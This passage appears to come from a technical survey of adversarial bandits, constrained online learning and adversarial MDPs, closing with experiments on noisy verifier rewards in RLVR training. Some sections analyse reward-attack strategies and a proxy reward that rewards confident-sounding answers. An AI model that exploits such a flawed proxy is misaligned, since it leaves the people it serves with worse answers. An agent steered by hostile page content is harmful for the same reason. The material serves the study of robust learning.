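An algorithm can still do well on average, because when it notices the change, it plays one arm before and the other after, and earns more than either arm would alone. A learner that falls 50,000 behind the best arm in one run out of 100 and finishes 500 ahead in the other 99 has an average regret of only 5. Auer and Chiang's algorithm, SAPO, offsets losses with gains in this way to achieve a pseudo-regret of ln T on random rewards and nearly √T on adversarial ones. Pseudo-regret compares the learner's average total with that of the arm that is best on average. An adaptive adversary can remove the gains by lowering the improved arm's rewards again once the learner has noticed the change, and then the average true regret is large too. A designer who can't tolerate one disastrous run should be wary of any guarantee of this kind, including the ones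 that follow.

### One rule for both cases

Tsallis-INF, the algorithm that Zimmert and Seldin introduced, has no test and never switches. In each round it chooses the probabilities that minimise

$$\sum_i p_i \hat L_i - 2\sqrt{t} \sum_i \sqrt{p_i}.$$

The first term favours arms with low estimated losses, which it computes in the same way as Exp3. The second term favours spreading the probability around. (It is a form of Tsallis entropy, hence the name.) Setting the derivative to zero gives

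$$p_i = \frac{t}{(\hat L_i - x)^2},$$

where x is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are two arms and 10,000 rounds have passed. If one arm's estimated total loss is 100 higher than the other's, which could easily be temporary, Tsallis-INF plays it with probability 22 per cent. If the difference is 1,000, the probability falls to 0.8 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for Exp3 above. When the rewards are random, the difference grows like Δt, so the probability of playing the worse arm falls like 1/(Δ²t). Over T rounds, this adds up to about (ln T)/Δ² plays of the worse arm, the same order as UCB, though the algorithm is given neither Δ nor T.

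### Why the regret limits itself

The proof that Tsallis-INF has both rates is short enough to follow with two arms. Write p for the average probability of playing the worse arm in round t. For any losses at all, the general analysis gives

$$\text{Regret} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} c \sqrt{\frac{p_t}{t}},$$

where c is a constant. Lee and Orabona give a simplified proof in which c is 16 for losses between 0 and 1. Since p is never more than 1, the sum is at most 2c√T, which is the adversarial guarantee.

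If the losses are random, there is also an exact formula for the regret, because each play of the worse arm costs Δ on average:

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta\, p_t.$$

The trick is to write the regret as twice itself minus itself, and use the inequality for the doubled part and the formula for the part being subtracted:

$$\text{Regret} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( 2c \sqrt{\frac{p_t}{t}} - \Delta\, p_t \right) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{c^2}{\Delta\, t} \le \frac{c^2 (1 + \ln T)}{\Delta}.$$

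The second step, called the self-bounding argument, replaces each bracket by its largest value over all p. The square-root guarantee is reached only if the worse arm keeps a high probability throughout. With random losses, this would make the actual regret grow faster than the guarantee allows, so it can't happen.

The argument assumes only a fixed gap between the arms, not independent draws, so it also covers the alternating phases where UCB failed. Those phases barely affected Tsallis-INF. On ordinary random rewards, the better of its two versions did slightly worse than Thompson sampling and clearly better than UCB. The proof assumes a single best arm, but Zimmert and Seldin found that regret did not increase when they added other arms as good as the best one.

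Their proof also has better constants. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, it bounds the regret at about 750 if the rewards are random and about 5,660 however they are chosen. Even with this protection against an adversary, the long-run guarantee for random rewards is within a factor of two of the best possible when the gaps are small.

### A limited amount of corruption

The same proof works when an adversary alters otherwise random rewards within a corruption budget C. The alterations can change the learner's total by at most C, and the best arm's total by at most C, so the exact formula becomes an inequality:

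$$\text{Regret} \ge \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta\, p_t - 2C.$$

Subtracting the whole of this would add 2C to the final bound. When C is large, it is better to subtract only a fraction of it, and the best fraction gives a regret of order

$$\frac{\ln T}{\Delta} + \sqrt{\frac{C \ln T}{\Delta}}.$$

Zimmert and Seldin compare this with an earlier guarantee by Gupta and colleagues, of order (ln T)/Δ + KC. For two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, again without constants, the figures are:

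| Corruption budget C | Tsallis-INF | Earlier guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 138 | 138 |
| 100 | 256 | 338 |
| 1,000 | 510 | 2,138 |
| 10,000 | 1,314 | 20,138 |

For Tsallis-INF, the adversarial guarantee of 1,414 is the lower of the two once the budget C exceeds about 12,000, or 1.2 per cent of the rounds. The learner doesn't need to know C. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021) later refined the bound.

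These figures measure regret in the altered rewards. A designer who cares about the original rewards must add as much as 2C to them, so with a budget C of 1,000 the guarantee is about 2,510 instead of 510. Some loss proportional to C is unavoidable. An adversary with that budget can hide a gap of 0.1 for 10,000 rounds by lowering the better arm's rewards until both arms look the same. The learner then cannot tell which arm is better, so in at least one of the two possible cases it plays the worse arm at least half the time and loses at least 500.

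The guarantee also assumes that the adversary decides on its alterations before the learner makes its random pick, but Jun and colleagues point out that their attacker can wait until after the pick. To make an arm with a reward of 0.6 look like one with a reward of 0.4 in every round, an attacker who has to commit in advance needs a budget of 200,000. One who sees the pick first needs to alter the reward only when the learner plays that arm. An algorithm with a regret of 1,414 can play an arm with an apparent gap of 0.1 at most 14,140 times, so a budget of about 2,800 is enough. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves more generally that an attacker can make any algorithm whose regret per round shrinks to zero play an arm of the attacker's choice in nearly every round, with total tampering that becomes negligible compared with T. A bot that sees an advertisement before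 deciding whether to click on it has this advantage, so randomising the advertisements doesn't fully protect a website.

### Choosing one arm at the end

In best-arm identification, a learner tries the arms for a fixed number of rounds, then names one, and is judged only by its probability of naming the best arm. An engineer who tests 100 settings for a learning algorithm and keeps the best has this problem. In *Best of both worlds*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) prove that no algorithm for this problem can always have the best possible error rate for both random and adversarial rewards. The result first appeared in 2018, and the new version adds computer-checked proofs.

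Against an adversary, a learner can't do much better than playing all K arms equally often, and the number of rounds it needs is proportional to K/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the runner-up. With random rewards, it can quickly start playing the bad arms less. Suppose there are 100 arms, the runner-up is 0.01 worse than the best, and the other 98 are 0.1 worse. Equal play then needs on the order of a million rounds, while a good method for random rewards needs about 20,000.

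The adversary can exploit this neglect. Suppose the best arm in the first half of the run gives an average reward of 0.5 per round, and a neglected arm gives either 0.4 or 0.42. In the second half, the neglected arm gives 0.09 every round and all the others give nothing. Adding one round from each half, the neglected arm totals 0.49 or 0.51, against 0.5 for its rival. The right answer depends on a difference of 0.02 in the first half, when the learner rarely tried that arm, and nothing it sees later can help. A learner judged by regret loses only a little if it ends up slightly behind the best arm, but here choosing the slightly worse arm is a wrong answer.

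Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give an algorithm that is robust to adversarial rewards. On random rewards, its error rate is within logarithmic factors of the best that any such robust algorithm can achieve. On some problems, that best rate matches the optimum for algorithms designed only for random rewards, but on others it is higher.

### Larger choices and protected baselines

Recent work has extended the regret guarantees to more realistic decisions, such as a streaming service choosing several films at once for a particular viewer. *Efficient Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Contextual Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Li, Aleksić and colleagues, 2025) gives the first algorithm with both kinds of guarantee for this problem. Its regret is of order √T against an adversary and a power of ln T on random losses, ignoring further logarithmic factors, and a fixed amount of corruption adds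 only a constant. Even in the adversarial case, viewers arrive at random from a fixed distribution, so the adversary controls only how they respond.

Other algorithms use further structure in the losses. For example, *Data-dependent Bounds with T-Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees* (Nguyen, Ito and colleagues, 2025) exploits sparse losses, where only a few arms have a nonzero loss in any round. With 1,000 arms and at most five nonzero losses per round, its regret bound for adversarial losses is about a fifth of √(KT), ignoring constants.

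Many designers already have a system that works and don't want to lose much while they look for a better one. Ordinary algorithms may fall behind the existing system by order √T over T rounds. The DUET algorithm in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) limits that loss to order ln T. It also keeps its regret against the best fixed choice near √T for adversarial losses and at a power of ln T for random ones.

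DUET starts by following the baseline half the time and a learning algorithm the other half. If the learner's estimated regret exceeds a budget, DUET doubles the budget and restarts with less weight on the learner. If the baseline does worse than the best fixed choice by more than four times the budget, DUET doubles the learner's weight. The estimated gains from earlier increases in weight cover most of what the learner might lose later.

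The baseline must use every component of the possible choices at least occasionally. In a road network, it must sometimes use each road, but not necessarily every route. Without this condition, protecting the baseline so strictly can force a regret of order T/ln T against the best choice, because the protection keeps the learner from exploring the missing components enough. The protection also holds only on average, at any round fixed in advance, so a single run can fall further behind.

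### Regret when the reward is wrong

The regret of all these algorithms is calculated from the rewards they receive. Jun and colleagues observe that an adversarial bandit counts even a reward chosen by an adversary as real, since the learner's goal is still to maximise it. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues likewise look for the arm with the highest total reward, including any corruption. This makes sense if the rewards are the designer's actual profits, but not if they come from a faulty proxy.

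Suppose a system chooses between two styles of answer, the first with a true reward of 0.7 and the second with 0.5. The proxy scores the first correctly but gives the second 0.8 because it sounds more confident. Tsallis-INF receives random rewards with a gap of 0.1 in favour of the second style, and over a million rounds it tries the first only on the order of 1,400 times. Its regret in proxy reward is only about 140, but it loses nearly 200,000 in true reward. Exp3 would lose slightly less, because it takes longer to settle on the wrong style.

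If we treat the proxy's error as corruption, the proxy alters the second style's reward by 0.3 in every round, so C is 300,000 and the guarantee gives no useful bound on true reward. Protecting a baseline doesn't help either. If the baseline is the first style with an occasional trial of the second, DUET will count the move to the second style as an improvement.

The word "stochastic" is misleading here because it describes only how the rewards vary from one round to the next. A proxy that makes the same mistake every time can still produce stochastic rewards. Those rewards would pass all of SAO's checks, and the learner couldn't find the mistake however long it ran.

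## Which parts can be adversarial before learning becomes impossible?

An adversary who controls only the rewards raises a bandit learner's regret fairly little, from order ln T to order √T over T rounds. But if the adversary chooses the inputs to a prediction problem, the quantities that a constraint limits, or the dynamics, regret may grow in proportion to T, or the learner may need more episodes than anyone could run.

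### Random inputs and chosen inputs

The difference is easiest to see in prediction, which has only two components, the inputs and the labels. In each round the learner receives an input, predicts its label and then sees the correct label. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the labels are "low" and "high". A threshold rule labels every number below some cut-off low and the rest high, and the learner's goal is to do about as well as the best such rule. Regret is the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number the best threshold rule makes.

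Suppose first that the inputs are random, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an adversary chooses the labels. The learner can lay out 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds and weight each one by its record so far. This is what Exp3 does with arms, except that here the learner finds out how every threshold would have done. Over 1,000 rounds, its regret against the best of the N thresholds on the grid is at most

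$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, T \ln N} \approx 59.$$

The best threshold may lie between two on the grid, but only about one random input lands in a typical gap, so using the grid adds only a few mistakes. The adversary can still choose labels by coin toss, which makes the learner and every threshold wrong about half the time.

Now suppose the adversary chooses the inputs and the labels are fair coin tosses. The first input is 0.5. If its label is "high", the threshold must be at 0.5 or below, and the adversary presents 0.25 next. If its label is "low", the adversary presents 0.75. Each new input is the midpoint of the range where the threshold can still lie. The learner is again wrong half the time, since nobody can predict a coin toss, but this time some threshold has been right in every round. After 1,000 rounds the regret is about 500.

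This second problem is the one that nobody can learn, even though its labels aren't adversarial. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2018), in *Online Learning*, prove that in general the way the inputs arise determines how hard the problem is, however the labels arise.

Two measures of a class of rules explain the gap. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for thresholds, because a threshold can put any single number on either side, but no threshold labels 0.3 high and 0.6 low. Thresholds can therefore label 1,000 fixed inputs in only 1,001 ways. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of rounds in which each input can depend on the earlier labels and some rule still fits every possible sequence of labels. The halving trick works for any number of rounds, so the Littlestone dimension of thresholds is infinite.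 A finite VC dimension is enough for learning from random inputs, but if the adversary picks the inputs, an infinite Littlestone dimension makes the regret linear.

The adversary's advantage depends on placing each input precisely, though. After 20 rounds of halving, the range is about a millionth wide. If random noise shifts each input by up to about that much, the adversary can no longer hit the midpoint. The learner can use a finer grid of a billion thresholds with a regret of only about 100, because regret depends on the grid's size only through its logarithm. Rakhlin and colleagues show that even exponentially small noise makes this kind of problem learnable.

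A dishonest rater who mislabels randomly chosen outputs is like the first adversary. Someone who also decides which outputs the rater sees is like the second, and can do much more damage.

### Limits that change from round to round

A learner with a constraint has to keep both its total regret and its total violation low, where violation is the amount by which its costs exceed the limit. Here the limit is zero and costs lie between −1 and 1, so a negative cost is below the limit.

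If the losses are adversarial but the costs are random, regret and total violation of the cost limit can both grow as slowly as √T over T rounds. The learner averages the costs it has seen for each option and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. It then minimises regret over every mixture of options whose reduced cost estimate is within the limit. The mixtures whose true cost is within the limit nearly always stay available, so the learner can still play the best one. A mixture that exceeds the limit can be included only if the excess is less than about twice the margin. If the learner sees every option's cost, the margin shrinks like 1/√t, which sums to about 200 over 10,000 rounds.

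*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to problems with states and unknown but fixed dynamics. It doesn't let safe episodes make up for unsafe ones, since avoiding a collision today does not undo yesterday's crash. The paper shows that to respect the limits in every episode from the start, the learner must already know a policy that satisfies them with room to spare, and how much room it leaves. If such a policy exists but the learner has to find it, the total violation can still stay below a constant, however long the learner runs.

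None of this holds if an adversary chooses the costs. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) prove it in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, using a game small enough to work through by hand. In each round, the learner chooses to be bold or cautious, and Nature simultaneously chooses whether the round is good or bad.

| | Good round | Bad round |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | reward 1, cost −1 | reward 1, cost 1 |
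| Cautious | reward 0, cost −1 | reward −1, cost −1 |

The average cost must not exceed zero. Being bold always earns a higher reward, and the learner can be bold in every round without breaking this limit as long as at most half the rounds are bad. If every round is bad, it can be bold only half the time, and its average reward is then zero.

Nature sends bad rounds until the learner's share of bold choices falls to three quarters, then sends the same number of good rounds, and then starts again.

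If the share never falls to three quarters, the bad rounds never stop and the learner's average cost stays above 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. The learner therefore violates the constraint by more than 0.5 per round on average.

Suppose instead that the learner is bold for 600 bad rounds and then cautious for the next 200, which brings its share of bold rounds down to three quarters. Nature now sends 800 good rounds, and the learner is bold in all of them. Its total reward is 600 − 200 + 800 = 1,200. But half of the 1,600 rounds were good, so a learner that had been bold throughout would have met the constraint exactly and earned 1,600. The regret is therefore 400. The learner's total cost is −400, which leaves slack in the constraint that it can no longer use.

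A better learner can lose less, but its regret still returns to at least an eighth of the number of rounds at the end of every cycle. When a run of bad rounds ends, at least a quarter of the learner's choices so far have been cautious. The good rounds that follow can at most double the length of the game, so at least an eighth of all its choices are cautious by the end of the cycle. A cautious choice never earns more than 0, so the average reward is at most 7/8, compared with the 1 achievable in hindsight.

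When only the rewards are adversarial, the learner at least knows which options it may use. If the constraints are adversarial too, later rounds determine whether it could take a risk without violating them, and it must choose before seeing those rounds.

Mannor and colleagues also show that the highest average reward the learner can guarantee in this game equals the share of good rounds, so 0.5 when half are good. The learner can achieve this by being bold whenever the total cost so far is zero or less, and cautious otherwise. The total cost then never exceeds 1. Each cautious choice follows a bold choice in a bad round that raised the total to 1, and the two choices together earn at least as much as the number of good rounds in the pair. Every other choice is bold and earns 1.

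### Settling for a lower benchmark

The learner can't match the best strategy that satisfies the constraint on average, so one response is to use a less demanding benchmark. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) compares the learner only with decisions that satisfy the constraint in every round. Regret and violation can then both stay near √T, even if an adversary picks the losses and costs and the learner sees them only after deciding.

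In the game above, a mixture satisfies the constraint in every round only if it plays bold at most half the time. With equal numbers of good and bad rounds, the best such mixture earns 0.25 on average, compared with 1 for the original benchmark. The result is consistent with the impossibility proof because it compares the learner with this weaker mixture.

This choice of benchmark also means that a guarantee against an adversary does not necessarily cover random data, contrary to an early rule of thumb in the field. Yu and colleagues point out that with random costs, the natural benchmark is the best decision that satisfies the constraint on average. That decision may well exceed the limit in an unlucky round, and then the guarantee of an algorithm built for adversarial constraints doesn't apply to it. Their algorithm handles both cases, but with a separate analysis and slightly different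 settings for each.

Another fallback promises a fraction of the best possible reward. Suppose some safe strategy satisfies every constraint by at least ρ in every round. The learner can mix the best strategy, with weight w, and the safe one, with weight 1 − w. Even if the best strategy has the highest possible cost of 1, the mixture costs at most

$$w - (1-w)\rho, \quad \text{which is at most zero when} \quad w \le \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

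If rewards can't be negative, this mixture earns at least that fraction of the optimum. The fraction is a half for ρ = 1, the largest possible margin, one fifth for ρ = 0.25, and about 5 per cent for ρ = 0.05. The learner knows neither strategy in advance, but it can get close to this fraction by shifting its choices towards whatever has been satisfying the constraints.

*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) gives a single algorithm for problems with states. When the costs are random, it achieves √T regret and violation, even if no policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare. When the costs are adversarial, its violation is still of order √T, and it earns close to the fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward any policy could earn without constraints. This requires the safe policy to have its margin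 in every state and action it uses, not just on average. The adversarial guarantee also lets safe episodes cancel unsafe ones, while the guarantee for random costs does not.

A fifth of the optimum is a poor result if the costs are nearly always well behaved. Stradi and colleagues address this case in their February 2026 paper on constrained bandits, where the corruption budget C covers only the constraints. If the learner sees the cost of every option after each round, both regret and violation are of order √T + C, even if the learner doesn't know C.

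Corrupted costs can temporarily make the best mixture appear to exceed the cost limit, so the algorithm keeps a little weight on every option. This lets it return quickly to a mixture it had ruled out.

The guarantee is much weaker if the learner sees only the cost of the option it chose. With adversarial losses, it may never settle on the best mixture, and so may never try the options in it often enough to learn their costs. Stradi and colleagues make it try all the options evenly for the first T^β rounds, where the designer sets β. Without constants and logarithms, the figures for a million rounds are:

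| What the learner sees | Budget C | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every cost | 100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Chosen cost only, β = 1/2 | 100 | 101,000 | 1,100 |
| Chosen cost only, β = 3/4 | 100 | 34,800 | 31,700 |
| Every cost | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chosen cost only, β = 1/2 | 1,000 | no useful bound | 2,000 |
| Chosen cost only, β = 3/4 | 1,000 | 63,200 | 32,600 |

The same method gives a designer far more protection if she can measure the cost of options the system didn't choose, for instance by running a harm classifier on several candidate answers. If she can't, she has to decide in advance whether she would rather risk regret or violation.

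### Dynamics that change every episode

In a problem with states, the learner can still learn when an adversary chooses new losses for every episode, as long as the dynamics stay fixed. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) proves a regret of order HS√(AK) when the learner has to discover the dynamics. Here H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and K the number of episodes (K was the number of arms in the bandit problems). The paper's method improves the policy directly and matches the best earlier rate. With 10 steps, 20 states, 4 actions and a million episodes, the rate is 400,000 before constants, or 0.4 per episode out of a possible 10. If the learner already knows the dynamics, the paper's rate falls to about 53,000.

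Fixed dynamics help because they give each policy a fixed occupancy measure, meaning that how often it visits each state doesn't change between episodes. The policy's loss is then a weighted sum of the adversary's losses with fixed weights, which the learner can estimate once and reuse. If the adversary also changes the dynamics, the same policy can lead to different states in different episodes, and what the learner found out earlier may no longer apply.

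The proof that this makes learning impossible uses a combination lock. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) introduced the argument, and Schlisselberg and colleagues have since refined it. The adversary picks a secret sequence of H actions. At each step, one of two states is good and the other is bad. The right action keeps the learner in the good state, while a wrong one sends it to the bad state for the rest of the episode. The learner incurs a loss only at the end of the episode. That loss is 1 with probability one half in the bad state, and with slightly lower probability in the good one.

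The lock would be easy to solve if its dynamics were fixed. From the good state, three of the four actions lead to one next state and the remaining one leads to the other, so the learner can find the right action at each step by trying all four. This takes about 40 episodes for a 10-step lock and doesn't require the losses.

The adversary prevents this by swapping the names of the two states at random at every step of every episode. Seeing "state 1" now tells the learner nothing about whether its last action was right. It gets a clue only from the final loss, and only when all ten actions were correct. Each complete sequence is therefore like a separate arm of a bandit, and there are A^H of them. The square-root rate for bandits becomes

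$$\text{Regret} \ge \text{constant} \times \sqrt{A^H K}.$$

With 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible action sequences, so a learner could not try each one even once in a million episodes. Adding two more steps multiplies the number of sequences by 16.

The adversary needs no special knowledge of the learner, because it can fix the secret and all the swaps beforehand, but it does need the learner to see only its own path. Schlisselberg and colleagues show that if the learner sees the full dynamics after each episode, regret no longer has to grow exponentially with H, even if the learner still sees only the losses it incurred. The learner can then decode the names of the states and tell exactly where it went wrong.

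Letting the learner see each round's dynamics and losses afterwards solves the statistical problem but not the computational one. With this feedback, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions*, achieve regret of order √T over T rounds, assuming that the effect of the starting state fades at a steady rate under any policy. But their method keeps a weight for every policy it compares itself with, and 20 states and 4 actions give about a trillion policies, even counting only those that never randomise. According to Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, sublinear regret is computationally hard in general even with this much feedback.

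Some of the difficulty also comes from the benchmark. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) considers an opponent who plays a random 0 or 1 at each step of an episode, where the learner scores a point for matching the last move. No learner can expect more than half a point per episode. But a policy with memory, chosen in hindsight, can recognise each past episode by its opening moves and give the answer that was right in that episode. Such a policy averages at least three quarters of a point, unless there are enough episodes for the openings to repeat. With 30 steps per episode, the regret is at least a quarter of a point per episode for the first 268 million episodes. The learner cannot avoid this regret, because the benchmark policy is a lookup table of past answers that would not help in new episodes. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* avoids such problems by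 comparing the learner only with the score it could guarantee against the worst possible opponent.

### A budget, or a few bad steps

A corruption budget can also help when the dynamics are mostly stable. Jin and colleagues measure how far the transition table in each episode departs from a fixed one. At each step, they take the largest total change in next-state probabilities for any state and action, which is at most 2, and add these changes over all steps and episodes to get C. They prove that a learner that isn't told C can achieve regret of order √K + C, even if the losses are completely adversarial. With such losses, earlier algorithms for corrupted dynamics could have linear regret even if the dynamics never changed.

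When the amount of corruption, C, is known, the basic version of the algorithm keeps an uncertainty set for the dynamics, as a robust planner does. It widens this set in proportion to C divided by the number of times the learner has tried the action, so a fixed amount of corruption hardly matters with enough data.

If an adversary controls all 10 steps in 1,000 out of a million episodes, C is at most 20,000, which adds about 0.02 to the regret per episode, ignoring constant factors. If it instead controls one step in every episode, like the vulnerable router in the first section, C can reach 2 million, or 2 per episode, and running more episodes doesn't improve the guarantee.

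Schlisselberg and colleagues avoid the problem by using quantities that the adversary can't change. Suppose the vulnerable router sends each packet to node X or node Y. Under the current policy, a packet reaches its destination with probability 0.9 from X and 0.4 from Y. If the adversary sends 80 per cent of packets to X, the overall success rate is 0.80. If it sends 10 per cent there, the rate is 0.45. The adversary can change this overall rate without affecting the success probabilities from X and Y.

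A conditioned occupancy measure μ records such stable numbers. For each possible outcome c of the adversarial steps, meaning where the system was, what it did and where it landed, μ gives the frequency of every later state and action as if the adversary had allowed that outcome. The ordinary occupancy measure in episode k is then

$$q_k(s,a) = \sum_c \mu(s,a,c)\, f_k(c),$$

where f is the probability with which the adversary allows outcome c in that episode. The learner optimises μ, which keeps its meaning from one episode to the next. It treats f multiplied by the loss as if it were an ordinary adversarial loss, and learning with adversarial losses is a problem that already has a solution.

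The price is that the learner must keep separate records for each outcome, and the number of outcomes multiplies with each adversarial step. If there are Λ of these steps and they come one after another, the main term of the regret is of order

$$H\sqrt{K S^3 A^{\Lambda+1}}.$$

The regret bound is exponential in the number of adversarial steps, but no longer in the length of the episode. With 4 actions and one adversarial step in an episode of 10, the factor under the square root is 4² = 16, compared with 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 when the whole episode is adversarial. Other things being equal, the learner needs 1/65,536 as many episodes to reach the same regret per episode.

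The new rate contains S³ where the fully adversarial one contains S, which offsets some of its advantage. Regret depends on the square root of these terms, so the factor of 65,536 becomes an advantage of 256, and with 20 states the extra S² reduces that to about 13. For episodes of 20 steps, the advantage is about 13,000. The method is therefore most valuable for long episodes with very few weak points, since five adversarial steps in a row already bring the factor to 4,096.

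The algorithm also requires the set of adversarial steps as input. When that set is unknown, Schlisselberg and colleagues run one copy of the algorithm for each possible set and use Exp3 to choose among the copies. Only the chosen copy is updated after an episode, so keeping them all up to date requires choosing a copy at random in a fraction K^(−1/3) of the K episodes, or 1 per cent of a million. This adds a term of order K^(2/3) to the regret. Ignoring other factors, that is 10,000 over a million episodes, compared with 1,000 when the adversarial steps are known. Bringing the regret per episode down to 0.01 would take a million episodes instead of 10,000. Schlisselberg and colleagues doubt that this is the best possible rate.

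Engineers often know which steps are vulnerable. An AI agent that reads one untrusted web page at a fixed point in each task has one adversarial step, while an agent that browses such pages throughout is much closer to the combination lock. These rates don't carry over to language models, though, because they all depend on the learner meeting the same states repeatedly, and the text that makes up a language model's state rarely repeats.

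### What each component costs

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and powers of S and H. The benchmark is the best fixed choice in hindsight unless the table gives another.

| What the adversary controls | What the learner can guarantee | What the guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Regret √T | Random inputs and a finite VC dimension |
| Inputs | Regret √T; linear for thresholds | A finite Littlestone dimension, or a little noise in the inputs |
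| Bandit losses | Regret √T, and ln T if they turn out random | Bounded losses, and a clear best arm for ln T |
| Losses, with random constraints | Regret and violation √T | Some policy that meets the constraints on average |
| Constraints | Never both sublinear in general | No assumption on the costs |
| Constraints, against decisions that are safe in every round | Regret and violation √T | Such a decision exists, and the learner sees each round's losses and costs afterwards |
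| Constraints, against a fraction of the optimum | Violation √T and close to ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward | A strategy that is safe by a margin ρ in every round |
| Constraints, within a budget C | Regret and violation √T + C | The learner sees the cost of every option |
| Losses, with fixed dynamics | Regret √(AK) | States that recur |
| Dynamics at every step | Regret √(A^H K) | Short episodes, or exponentially many of them |
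| Dynamics, within a budget C | Regret √K + C | A total change that grows more slowly than K |
| Dynamics at Λ known steps | Regret √(A^(Λ+1) K) | Few such steps, one after another |
| Dynamics at Λ unknown steps | An extra K^(2/3) | The learner knows how many there are |

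## What happens in language-model training when reward errors are random or systematic?

Language models rarely encounter the same state twice, so the evidence on how reward errors affect them comes more from experiments than from regret bounds. In these experiments, researchers take a task with a reliable verifier, add a known kind of error to the rewards, train a model on the faulty rewards, and test it with the original verifier.

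Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to each question, a verifier scores each answer 1 or 0, and training makes the answers that scored 1 more likely.

### How random errors shrink the learning signal

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, compares each answer with the others to the same question. If answer i has reward r, its advantage is

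$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

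Now suppose the verifier makes random errors. It accepts a wrong answer with probability FP (the false-positive rate) and rejects a right one with probability FN (the false-negative rate). A right answer then earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN}.$$

With a false-positive rate of 10 per cent and a false-negative rate of 20 per cent, right answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so the difference, J, is 0.7. Subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't change this difference, and dividing by the standard deviation σ turns it into J/σ.

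Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does to training. If p is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly and η is the learning rate, the simplest version of their equation is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, p^2 (1-p)^2.$$

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, however slowly. If J is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers, and if J is negative, right answers die out. If the model never gets a question right, training doesn't change that, because there are no right answers to reinforce.

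A verifier can have high accuracy but a J of zero. For example, one that accepts every answer is 90 per cent accurate when 90 per cent of the answers are right.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the verdicts of the unit tests. The model solved 12.8 per cent of a separate set of problems before training. After 1,410 steps the results were:

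| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives do more damage than false negatives. Their formula suggests that this depends on how good the model already is. At the starting accuracy, σ is about 0.19 for the verifier that makes only false negatives and 0.44 for the one that makes only false positives, so the first gives a stronger signal. Once the model gets more than half its answers right, the second gives the stronger signal. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* did find that false negatives do more damage, in two even smaller Qwen models trained on school mathematics.

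The equation also implies that random errors change how fast the model learns but not its final accuracy. With a J of 0.5, training should take roughly twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy. The coding runs were too short to check this. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested it by letting the model write more answers per question, but the gap in accuracy persisted, and the extra computing brought sharply diminishing returns. A KL penalty also changes the prediction, because training then settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull towards the reference policy. A lower J permanently moves that point towards the reference policy.

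### How much random error can a model tolerate?

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested random reward errors in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards for a random share of them, so that wrong answers to those problems scored 1 and right answers scored 0. With 40 per cent of problems flipped, J is 0.2, yet the model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, still rose from about 5 per cent to a peak of 72.02 per cent, compared with 75.85 per cent without flips. With 50 per cent flipped, J is zero, and the model failed to learn.

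Other models tolerate fewer reward errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers*. They point out that in the same experiments, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, collapsed when 30 per cent of rewards were flipped. J was 0.4, so the formula predicted only slower learning.

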